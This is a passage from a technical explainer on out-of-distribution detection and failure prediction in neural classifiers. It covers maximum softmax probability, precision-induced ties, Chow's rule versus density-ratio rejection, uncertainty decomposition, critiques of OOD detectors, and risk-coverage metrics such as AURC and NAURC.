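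On speech, they trained the module with artificial hiss and rumble and tested it with other sounds, such as traffic and restaurant noise. Average AUROC rose from 80% with MSP to 97% with the module. For restaurant noise alone, it rose from 68% to 95%. On MNIST, they trained the module with blurred, rotated and noisy digits, and average AUROC rose from 93% to 100%. The MNIST gain on noise is less surprising because the module was trained on noisy digits, but AUROC also rose from 87% to 100% for typeface letters, which were not in its training distortions.

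MSP did poorly in this speech test because the noise barely affected the classifier. This classifier, a different network from the earlier speech model, labelled about 30% of short audio segments wrongly whether the recordings were clean or distorted, so its probabilities changed little. The module could still detect the distortion, but rejecting the distorted recordings would have thrown away answers about as accurate as those on clean ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that detecting an unusual input may still be important even when it doesn't impair classification. They tested the module only on OOD detection, so the experiment is no evidence that it would also predict errors better than MSP.

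### Setting a threshold without OOD examples

Often there is no sample of OOD inputs on which to test candidate thresholds. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, proposed using misclassified ID inputs instead. Running the classifier on labelled data held out from training identifies these inputs. The threshold that best separates correct from incorrect classifications then also serves for OOD detection.

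One experiment compared the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with a separate confidence output that the networks were trained to produce. It used three CIFAR-10 networks and a pool of out-of-distribution (OOD) images of objects and scenes. The table gives the detection error for each score in percent. Detection error is the average of the share of in-distribution inputs rejected and the share of OOD inputs accepted.

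| Network | MSP, threshold from OOD inputs | MSP, threshold from misclassified inputs | Trained confidence, threshold from OOD inputs | Trained confidence, threshold from misclassified inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 11.6 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 12.7 |
| WideResNet | 12.4 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 10.6 |
| VGG13 | 11.7 | 12.3 | 9.1 | 10.8 |

The stand-ins increased detection error by at most 0.6 points with MSP and by 0.9 to 1.8 points with the trained confidence output. The trained output still had lower error than MSP on two of the three networks.

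The threshold chosen from misclassified inputs was higher than the best OOD threshold in every test, so it accepted fewer OOD inputs but rejected more ID inputs. A higher threshold would be expected if misclassified inputs tend to have higher scores than OOD inputs. Consistent with this, Hendrycks and Gimpel's average MSP for a CIFAR-10 classifier was 80% on misclassified inputs and 72% on SUN scenes. DeVries and Taylor consider the higher threshold a practical advantage because it is also the best one for detecting the classifier's errors.

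The method only chooses a threshold on the score, so it can't improve how the score ranks images. DeVries and Taylor did not include random noise in the pool for this test. When they tested noise separately, MSP on the DenseNet had an AUROC of only 75% for Gaussian noise, compared with 94% for the pooled images. Even the best threshold for that noise left a detection error of 19%. The misclassified images used as stand-ins may also be scarce when the classifier is accurate. The three networks misclassified between 3% and 5% of test images, so 1,000 held-out images would supply only about 30 to 50 stand-ins.

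### When different probabilities round to 1

Hendrycks and Gimpel advised other researchers to compare new detectors with MSP computed from their own classifiers, and many still make this comparison. *VOLTA* (2026) describes MSP as the simplest and most widely used baseline for OOD detection, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compares detectors against it on images of plant disease. An error in computing MSP can therefore make other scores look better than they are.

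Jaeger and colleagues came across such an error when they stored their networks' logits as 16-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones to save disk space. MSP became much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and part of the problem remained when they went back to 32 bits.

The cause lies in how computers store numbers close to 1. If $m$ is the predicted class, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $\exp(v_m)$ gives

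$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1+r} \qquad r = \sum_{k \neq m} \exp(v_k - v_m)$$

As the gap between the top logit and the others grows, $r$ shrinks towards zero and MSP approaches 1. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so it stores $1+r$ as exactly 1 when $r$ is below about $5 \times 10^{-4}$ at 16 bits, $6 \times 10^{-8}$ at 32 bits and $10^{-16}$ at 64 bits.

With two classes, $r$ depends only on the difference between the logits. The table shows when the computed MSP becomes exactly 1.

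| Lead of the top logit | $r$ | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $7 \times 10^{-3}$ | below 1 | below 1 | below 1 |
| 10 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | **1** | below 1 | below 1 |
| 20 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | **1** | **1** | below 1 |
| 40 | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | **1** | **1** | **1** |

An input whose top logit leads by 40 should rank above one whose top logit leads by 20, but at 32 bits both scores round to 1, so the inputs tie. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) proves in general that once the largest output has rounded to 1, raising the top logit further doesn't change it. The same rounding can also disturb training. In *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026), it removes the correct class's contribution to a weight update but leaves the small contributions of the wrong classes.

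Jaeger and colleagues measured the damage on a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. These are its results for failure prediction on CIFAR-10:

| Precision | MSPs rounded to 1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 92.2% | 69.3% |
| 32 bits | 81.8% | 85.9% |
| 64 bits | 1.9% | 94.9% |

The network's accuracy was 98.8% throughout. It misclassified only about 124 of the 10,000 test images, so AUROC depended heavily on whether those images had tied scores. The ties also limit the choice of threshold. At 32 bits, even a threshold of 1 would accept more than four-fifths of the images, so a system could not use MSP to answer only the half it was most confident about.

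A convolutional network, an older type of image network, was less accurate on CIFAR-10 and produced fewer extreme probabilities. Only 1.5% of its MSPs rounded to 1 at 32 bits, and its AUROC was 93.7% at both 32 and 64 bits. Ties do little harm if few of the tied predictions are wrong. On CIFAR-100, 30% of the vision transformer's MSPs rounded to 1 at 32 bits, but this lowered its AUROC by only 0.2 points.

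Jaeger and colleagues warn that the fault may affect any study that uses MSP with a vision transformer, including work on OOD detection. On CIFAR-10, computing MSP at 32-bit precision could by itself make a score that avoids softmax appear up to nine points better than MSP at failure prediction.

They recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before applying softmax, or dividing them by a constant larger than 1, which is called temperature scaling. Dividing by 10, for example, reduces a lead of 20 to 2, which is small enough for any of the three precisions. With more than two classes, however, temperature scaling also gives the lower-ranked classes more influence on the result and can change the order of the inputs. Converting to 64 bits keeps the original score. Ranking inputs by $-\log r$, computed directly from the logits, also keeps the original order, since this value rises with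 MSP, and it doesn't bunch up near 1.

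## Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs call for different rules

Hendrycks and Gimpel found MSP useful for both tasks, but it may not be the best score for either. If all the relevant probabilities were known, we could derive the best possible rule for each task. These two rules depend on different quantities and can reject entirely different inputs.

### The best rule for each task

For failure prediction, suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs $c$, which is between 0 and 1. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the most likely class, given the input:

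$$m(x) = \max_y P(y \mid x)$$

Accepting the prediction has an expected cost of $1 - m(x)$, the chance that it is wrong. Rejecting costs $c$. Rejection is therefore cheaper when

$$m(x) < 1 - c$$

This is Chow's rule. If sending a scan to a doctor is a tenth as bad as a wrong diagnosis, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. With $K$ classes, $m(x)$ is never below $1/K$, so rejecting an input is never better than answering if $c$ is $1 - 1/K$ or more (0.5 for two classes).

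If an application instead caps the share of inputs rejected, the best rule still ranks inputs by $m(x)$, and the cap determines the threshold. MSP is the network's estimate of $m(x)$, so a threshold on MSP is Chow's rule with estimated probabilities in place of true ones.

For OOD detection, suppose that rejecting an ID input and accepting an OOD input each cost 1. As before, $\alpha$ is the share of ID inputs, and $p_{\text{tr}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{OOD}}(x)$ are the densities of the two distributions, which measure how thickly their inputs cluster around $x$. Inputs near $x$ are ID in proportion to $\alpha\,p_{\text{tr}}(x)$ and OOD in proportion to $(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{OOD}}(x)$. Rejection is cheaper when the second quantity is larger:

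$$\frac{p_{\text{tr}}(x)}{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)} < \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

If accepting an OOD input is $k$ times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is multiplied by $k$. Both $k$ and the share of ID inputs affect only the threshold, so the density ratio gives the best ranking whatever their values.

Zhu and colleagues compare these two rules to explain why scores designed for OOD detection often make failure prediction worse. Chow's rule doesn't depend on how common an input is, while the density-ratio rule doesn't depend on its class. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derive both rules as special cases of a single rule for rejecting ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs.

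The rules also differ in how well a network can learn them from training data. Labelled examples contain information about $P(y \mid x)$, so a network can estimate $m(x)$ where it has enough examples. The density ratio also depends on $p_{\text{OOD}}$, and designers seldom have samples from that distribution.

### An example on a line

Suppose each input is a single number. Two equally common classes, A and B, have normal distributions with means of −2 and +2 and a variance of 1. The best classifier assigns negative numbers to A and positive ones to B, and it misclassifies 2.3% of ID inputs. OOD inputs are spread uniformly from −10 to 10 and are as common as ID inputs. Each rejection incurs a penalty of 0.1.

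The probability of the more likely class is

$$m(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4|x|}}$$

Softmax gives exactly this probability when the logits of A and B differ by $4x$, so even a simple network could represent it. The larger class probability reaches 0.9 at $|x| = \ln(9)/4$, so Chow's rule rejects inputs within about 0.55 of zero.

The OOD density is 1/20, or 0.05, everywhere in its range. With equal shares of ID and OOD inputs, the density rule rejects inputs where the ID density

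$$p_{\text{tr}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\varphi(x+2) + \varphi(x-2)\right]$$

is below 0.05, where $\varphi$ is the density of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This happens beyond 3.66 on either side. At zero, the ID density is 0.054, just enough for the rule to accept the input.

| | Chow's rule | Density-ratio rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs rejected | within 0.55 of zero | beyond 3.66 on either side |
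| Share of ID inputs rejected | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| Share of the classifier's errors rejected | 76% | almost none |
| Share of OOD inputs rejected | 5.5% | 63% |

The two rules never reject the same input. At $x = 8$, the probability of class B is within about $10^{-14}$ of 1, so Chow's rule accepts the answer. The ID density there is about $3 \times 10^{-9}$, and the OOD density is 16 million times higher. The input almost certainly came from neither class, although if it had come from one of them, that class would almost certainly be B.

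As a score, $m(x)$ has an AUROC of 0.96 for failure prediction but only 0.20 for OOD detection. Its AUROC for OOD detection is far below 0.5 because $m(x)$ rises with distance from zero, and most OOD inputs lie further from zero than most ID inputs. The density ratio has an AUROC of 0.84 for OOD detection.

The separation between the two reject regions depends on the share of OOD inputs. If that share rose from 50% to 60%, the density rule would reject inputs within 0.52 of zero as well as those beyond 3.40.

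### The link depends on where the OOD inputs lie

Now suppose instead that the OOD inputs have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and are again as common as ID inputs. Most of them fall between the two classes. The density ratio becomes

$$\frac{p_{\text{tr}}(x)}{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)} = e^{-2}\cosh(2x)$$

which is below 1 within 1.34 of zero. This region contains all of the inputs that Chow's rule rejects. Chow's rule now catches 42% of OOD inputs, and the density rule catches 98% of the classifier's errors. Both $m(x)$ and the density ratio increase steadily with distance from zero, so they rank the inputs identically, and no score could beat $m(x)$ on either task.

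| OOD inputs | AUROC of $m(x)$ for failure prediction | AUROC of $m(x)$ for OOD detection | Best possible AUROC for OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Normal around zero | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Both rows have the same classes, classifier and score, and OOD detection is about equally difficult in both for someone who knows where the OOD inputs lie. MSP's success at OOD detection therefore depends partly on which OOD inputs the test includes.

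A wider normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 3, gives an intermediate case in which the density rule rejects inputs within 1.02 of zero and beyond 3.46. Zhu and colleagues illustrate a similar case. They suggest that MSP is a strong baseline for both tasks because the two reject regions overlap between the classes, and that it fails on OOD inputs beyond the classes on either side.

A low ID density is not enough to identify an OOD input. With the OOD inputs normally distributed around zero, the ID density is 0.054 at $x = 0$ and 0.009 at $x = 4.5$. But an input at 0 is about 7 times as likely to be OOD as ID, while one at 4.5 is about 550 times as likely to be ID as OOD. Ranking by ID density is best only if the OOD density is the same everywhere. Zhang and Wischik similarly argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the likelihood ratio, another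 name for the density ratio, is the principled basis for OOD detection, and they point out that low density alone has failed as a test in deep learning.

Narasimhan and colleagues show that MSP can also fail when the OOD inputs come from a class missing from the training data. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs might also receive photographs of wolves. Suppose one photograph has a 50% chance of showing a wolf, 45% a dog and 5% a cat. The classifier has no wolf class, so at best it learns to split all the probability between dog and cat in the same ratio, which gives 90% for dog. Another photograph has a 50% chance of showing a cat and a 50% chance of showing a dog, so its MSP is 50%. A threshold on MSP therefore rejects the second photograph before the first, even though only the first might show a wolf.

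They call the best rule here the "opposite" of MSP because it rejects an input when its MSP is above a threshold. But that threshold varies from input to input, so the result does not mean that inputs with a higher MSP are generally more likely to be new. In another of their examples, the known classes are always tied, so MSP is the same for every input and contains no information about the new class.

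### Ambiguous data and lack of data

Researchers divide a classifier's uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the data. A blurred photograph may fit both a cat and a dog, and more training examples would not settle which it shows. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine which model is right. A network trained on only three photographs of a rare breed may be unsure about a fourth, and more examples would help.

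One way to separate them is to consider many sets of network parameters $\theta$ that fit the training data, and compare their predictions. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the standard formula:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

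Here $H$ is entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. The last term, the mutual information between the label and the parameters, measures how much the networks disagree. Suppose two networks classify two photographs:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 50% cat | 50% cat | 50% cat | 1 bit | 0 |
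| Second photograph | 100% cat | 0% cat | 50% cat | 0 | 1 bit |

The averages are the same for both photographs, even though the networks agree that the first is ambiguous and disagree completely about the second. A single network gives only one set of probabilities. If it gives 50% for cat, the photograph may be ambiguous or the network may have learned too little about animals like that one, and we can't tell which from the softmax output.

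The training loss combines the two in a similar way. Zhu and colleagues divide the expected loss into an aleatoric part, which would remain even if the network predicted the true class probabilities, and an epistemic part, which comes from the difference between its predictions and those probabilities.

Chow's rule concerns the ambiguity that remains when the class probabilities are known, so epistemic uncertainty might seem the natural score for OOD detection. Many methods estimate it for this purpose, including deep ensembles, which compare the predictions of separately trained networks.

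This can fail in the example on a line. Suppose limited data leave it unclear whether the logits differ by $3x$ or $5x$. At $x = 8$, both versions give class B a probability of almost 1, so they show almost no disagreement, even though the input is almost certainly OOD.

Li and colleagues object more generally that epistemic uncertainty disappears as the amount of ID data grows and the range of plausible parameters shrinks, but OOD inputs do not. They tested this by training a final layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of an existing image network. They estimated the uncertainty in the layer's parameters with a Laplace approximation, which models it as a normal distribution. With more training data, the distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the result for a single set of parameters.

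The experiment used a linear layer on fixed features, so enough data will determine its parameters. In a larger network, different parameter values could produce the same predictions on every ID input but different predictions on other inputs, so some epistemic uncertainty about OOD inputs might remain. The argument shows that epistemic uncertainty can fail to identify OOD inputs, but not how often it fails in practice.

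### Do OOD detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues extend this criticism to all OOD detectors based on a classifier trained only on ID classes. Some of these detectors measure the classifier's uncertainty about the label, and others measure how far an input's features are from those of the training examples. Neither measures whether the input came from another distribution, so Li and colleagues call the whole approach misspecified and say that no minor change to the score will fix it.

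Training doesn't encourage a classifier to learn differences that don't help separate its training classes. In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 was 95% accurate on those classes, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. A score based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average relative to their usual spread, detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 54%.

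To see how much information features contain, they took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features. Even after training on OOD features, the classifier could not cleanly separate the harder OOD images from ID images. They call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses those features, but this claim is too strong because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. A curved boundary, such as the ones Mahalanobis distance produces, might separate some of the remaining images.

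They also found that useful information can be hard to pick out. Using both ID and OOD images, they reduced the features to between 32 and 256 dimensions, choosing the number that worked best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For one network, however, the dimensions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from new classes, made detection worse on textures and photographs of plants and animals. Without a sample of the OOD inputs, a designer would not know which dimensions to keep. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* cites theoretical work that offers no general guarantee that a rule fitted to one OOD distribution will transfer to another.

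The second set of experiments concerns label uncertainty. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label is reasonable. These images are ID, but the networks were much less certain about them than about other ID images, and the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. The networks made the opposite error on striped textures, which are OOD but received the same confidence as ID images. Logit-based scores did little better than chance on these textures. In a smaller test, a network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

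MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5% across 14 networks and three OOD datasets. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports a later test on different images, in which FPR95 was above 50% for every supervised network, even with the best of 21 detectors.

One of their language experiments is weaker evidence. They used a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions. At least 95% of the pairs passed the threshold, which is no better than random scores would do. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift, and a detector that rejected SNLI would discard many answers that could be correct.

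How much the criticism matters also depends on the task. Chow's rule requires uncertainty about the label, so a score that measures it can suit failure prediction but not OOD detection. Even for OOD detection, a score that measures something other than unfamiliarity may work well if the two are correlated, as in the example with OOD inputs between the classes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that existing detectors sometimes achieve reasonable results, but their experiments show that we cannot rely on this when the OOD inputs are unknown.

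### Proposed remedies

Li and colleagues tested several common remedies besides epistemic uncertainty. The simplest was to add a Mahalanobis score to MSP, in the hope that each would catch what the other missed. This can help only if at least one of the scores contains the necessary information. The combination helped some networks detect textures, but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on plants and animals.

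Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the network on outliers as well as ID data, teaching it to spread its probability evenly over the classes for any outlier. With a CIFAR-10 network, this improved detection on most of the new-class datasets but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on inputs under covariate shift, such as corrupted images of the ten classes. The network had learned to give uncertain predictions for unfamiliar images that it could otherwise have classified.

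They also tried giving the classifier an extra class for OOD inputs. They trained the network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. The extra class gives the classifier a "none of these" option, but the approach depends on having OOD examples that resemble the OOD inputs the classifier will receive.

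Larger networks and more training data helped more consistently. The table shows the FPR95 of MSP for a standard network trained on ImageNet and for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale image data.

| OOD images | ResNet-50 | ViT-G/14 DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 77% | 56% |
| Textures | 66% | 48% |
| Plants and animals | 70% | 45% |

The improvement is considerable, but the larger network still accepted about half of the OOD images. Some gains from more training data may also occur because that data included the supposedly new classes. Li and colleagues found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for networks first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD's images come.

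A more accurate classifier does not always detect OOD inputs better. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture but different training methods. Averaged over 21 detectors, OOD detection improved as accuracy rose to 76%, the accuracy of the standard network, and then declined slightly.

The last remedy Li and colleagues examined was to model the distribution of the inputs themselves. They show that a model that fits the ID inputs better can be worse at detecting OOD inputs. In their example, ID inputs have a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs have one with mean 2. A normal model centred at 0 describes the ID inputs perfectly. Moving its centre far to the left makes it describe them poorly but improves detection, because its density then falls steadily from left to right, as the density ratio does.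 They found a similar conflict in ImageNet features, where simplifying a model's estimate of the ID features' spread worsened its fit to those features but improved its detection of ImageNet-OOD.

Density also depends on how the inputs are described. For example, measuring brightness on a logarithmic scale instead of a linear one changes which images have low density. The density ratio stays the same because both densities change by the same factor.

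*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responds to Li and colleagues and considers the two sets of findings complementary. In 19 settings across seven datasets, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels had an AUROC between 87% and 100%, and no detector without those labels matched it. But some apparent failures came from a faulty test. A detector had an AUROC of 33% on office memos because they were labelled OOD even though the model had been trained on them. Removing memos from the training data and retraining raised the AUROC to 91%. Li and colleagues' criticism doesn't apply to failures that disappear when the test is corrected.

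*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) offers a partial remedy for classifiers trained on images from a single domain, using a second network, the teacher, to guide the classifier's training. With a ResNet-50, this improved the average result of each of the eight scores tested against images from other domains. For example, the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance fell from 26% to 14%. These results suggest that better features can reduce the problem, but the gains were smaller and less uniform with DINOv2, and detecting OOD inputs from the same domain remains largely unsolved, according to the paper.

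### Misclassified inputs are harder to tell from OOD inputs

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024) found that detectors have much more trouble distinguishing OOD inputs from misclassified ID inputs than from correctly classified ones. They compared four detectors on a CIFAR-10 classifier, averaging over four OOD datasets. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of correctly classified ID images, the detectors also accepted between 11% and 37% of OOD images. When it was set to accept 95% of misclassified ID images, they accepted between 39% and 85% of OOD images. GODIN's rate, for example, rose from 16% to 43%.

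Their own detector, AbeT, divides the logits by a temperature that the network computes for each input. A higher temperature makes the prediction less confident, so during training the network can reduce its loss by assigning high temperatures to examples it misclassifies. LeVine and colleagues believe that it then treats OOD inputs like those examples. As evidence, they trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on textures. After three passes through the training data, its training accuracy was 88% and its AUROC for OOD detection was 96%. After eight, its training accuracy was 98% and its AUROC was 8%. This fits their explanation, since few errors remained to learn from. But the AUROC was only 37% after the first pass, when the network still misclassified half of the training examples, so many training errors are not enough for good detection.

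Even the best possible OOD score, the density ratio, shows this gap in the example on a line, so the gap alone does not mean that the detectors are poor. With uniform OOD inputs, the density ratio has an AUROC of 0.85 against correctly classified ID inputs and 0.69 against misclassified ones. With OOD inputs normally distributed around zero, the figures are 0.87 and 0.27. The misclassified inputs lie between the classes, where ID inputs are relatively rare, so a good OOD detector will often give them low scores.

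Low-confidence errors seem to account for most of the overlap. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studied classifiers trained with some incorrect labels. About 93% of their errors were low-confidence, and the scores of these errors overlapped with those of OOD inputs. Correctly classified inputs remained easier to separate from OOD inputs.

Krumpl and colleagues investigated whether OOD detectors are just identifying misclassified inputs. They compared OOD inputs separately with correctly classified and misclassified ID inputs, as *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) had done. Two detectors performed almost the same in both comparisons: GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, and NNGuide, which combines the network's output with its features. Both were close to chance at failure prediction. A score that has the same range of values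 for correctly classified and misclassified inputs is well suited to OOD detection, but users cannot rely on it to identify wrong answers.

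## Measuring the errors that get through: risk and coverage

A hospital that installs a classifier with a reject option needs to know what fraction of scans the classifier will label and what fraction of those labels will be wrong. The first fraction is called coverage and the second selective risk, and AUROC doesn't give either of them.

### From a ranking to a curve

Suppose the system receives $N$ inputs and accepts $n(t)$ of them at threshold $t$, including $w(t)$ that it should have rejected. Then

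$$\text{coverage} = \frac{n(t)}{N} \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{w(t)}{n(t)}$$

If all inputs are ID, $w(t)$ counts the accepted misclassifications. If some are OOD, it counts accepted OOD inputs too.

In the earlier example, score A ranked ten inputs C C C O C C O M O M, and score B ranked them C M C C M C O C O O. Lowering the threshold past one input at a time gives these values:

| Coverage | Errors accepted, A | Selective risk, A | Errors accepted, B | Selective risk, B |
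|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 2 | 0.29 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 80% | 3 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 4 | 0.44 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 5 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.50 |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. As coverage increases, the curve rises when the system accepts an error and falls when it accepts a correct answer after an earlier error. At full coverage, the system accepts every input, so all scores for the same classifier give the same risk.

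A designer can read a threshold off the curve. If the selective risk must not exceed 20%, score A allows a coverage of 60%, while score B allows only 10%. A threshold chosen this way may do worse on new inputs, so an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv looks for the highest coverage that keeps the probability of exceeding the risk limit below a small, chosen value. Jaeger and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-100 with a limit of 15%. The risk reliably stayed within the limit on new images from the same distribution, but began to exceed it when they corrupted the images.

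### The area under the curve

To compare scores without fixing a threshold, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, used the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). With no tied scores, it is the average selective risk over all $N$ levels of coverage:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{w_k}{k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the number of errors among the $k$ highest-ranked inputs. A lower AURC is better. The AURC is 0.222 for score A and 0.356 for score B.

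Even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of 0.177 in this example. The classifier gets half of the ten inputs wrong, so the system has to accept some errors at any coverage above 50%. Random scores would have an average AURC of 0.5, the share of errors among all inputs.

The same formula works when some errors are worse than others, if $w_k$ is the sum of the losses instead of the number of errors. *VALUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) applied AURC to image segmentation, where a network outlines objects and an outline can be partly right. It based the loss on the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct regions. Using AUROC instead would require a cut-off to divide the outlines into right and wrong.

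### Comparing methods that change the classifier

Some methods for failure prediction also change the classifier's answers, for example by adding a term to its training loss. AUROC measures how well confidence scores separate a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, so each of these methods is evaluated on a different set of right and wrong answers.

Suppose two networks give ten ID inputs the same scores, but network 2 mislabels the three lowest-ranked inputs, which network 1 labels correctly.

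| | Inputs, highest score first | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | C C C C C C M C C C | 90% | 0.67 | 0.048 |
| Network 2 | C C C C C C M M M M | 60% | 1.00 | 0.113 |

The networks have the same selective risk up to 70% coverage, and network 2 has a higher risk beyond that. Network 2 is not the better choice at any coverage, yet its AUROC is perfect, because its three extra errors are easy to spot and replace the three correct answers that network 1 ranked below its one error.

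AUPR has a similar problem. Jaeger and colleagues note that when errors are the positive class, AUPR is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier makes the most mistakes. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) conclude that AUROC and AUPR allow a fair comparison only when the underlying classifier is the same. Zhu and colleagues advise reporting accuracy as well. This shows readers when the classifiers differ in accuracy, but it doesn't settle which system is better when one has the higher accuracy and the other the higher AUROC.

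This happened with ConfidNet, which adds a second network to a trained classifier. The second network learns to estimate the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class, and this estimate serves as the score. ConfidNet's developers had reported better AUROCs than those of dropout-averaged softmax. That method runs each image through the classifier many times, randomly switching off different units each time, and averages the softmax outputs. The largest average probability determines the label and serves as the score. Jaeger and colleagues used 50 runs per image and obtained these results:

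| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ConfidNet | 73.3% | **88.9%** | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout-averaged softmax | **75.5%** | 87.5% | **67.0** |
| CIFAR-10 | ConfidNet | 94.3% | **94.2%** | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout-averaged softmax | **94.5%** | 94.1% | **5.23** |

ConfidNet again had the higher AUROC, but dropout averaging prevented enough errors to give the lower AURC on both datasets. The differences on CIFAR-10 are too small to be strong evidence. On CIFAR-100, a user who chose by AUROC would have picked the system that lets more errors through on average.

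### Should a measure include accuracy?

An accurate classifier can have a good AURC despite a poor confidence score. Jaeger and colleagues also compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer on SVHN, the house-number dataset, using MSP as the score. The transformer had the better AURC (4.02 against 4.85, both multiplied by 1,000) but the worse AUROC (90.2% against 92.9%). It made fewer errors, with an accuracy of 97.7% against 96.1%, but its MSP was worse at picking them out. Designers who looked only at AURC could miss that the transformer might benefit from a better score.

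Jaeger and colleagues reply that preventing errors and detecting them serve the same purpose, so a measure should include both, and that AURC combines them without requiring a choice of weights. To compare scores, they keep the architecture and training the same as far as possible, so any remaining change in accuracy comes from the method itself.

In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance...*, a study of 523 ImageNet classifiers, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) preferred AUROC to AURC because the networks they compared had very different accuracies, and AUROC reduces the effect of those differences. They wanted to know which networks' confidence is most informative, whereas Jaeger and colleagues wanted to know which system lets the fewest errors through. AUROC suits the first purpose better than AURC does, though networks 1 and 2 show that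 it also depends on accuracy.

Geifman and colleagues tried to remove the classifier's contribution by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking, $\text{AURC}^*$. The result is the excess AURC:

$$\text{E-AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^* \qquad \text{AURC}^* \approx r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

where $r$ is the error rate at full coverage. The approximation is for large test sets. For the ten inputs, the exact value of $\text{AURC}^*$ is 0.177, which gives an E-AURC of 0.045 for score A and 0.179 for score B.

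The subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. Random scores have an AURC of $r$ on average, so their E-AURC is about $-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$. This is 0.049 for a classifier with a 5% error rate and 0.179 for one with a 20% error rate, although the scores are equally useless in both cases. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, therefore divide E-AURC by its value for random scores:

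$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^*}{r - \text{AURC}^*}$$

This normalised AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 on average for a random one, whatever the error rate. Score A gets 0.14 and score B 0.56.

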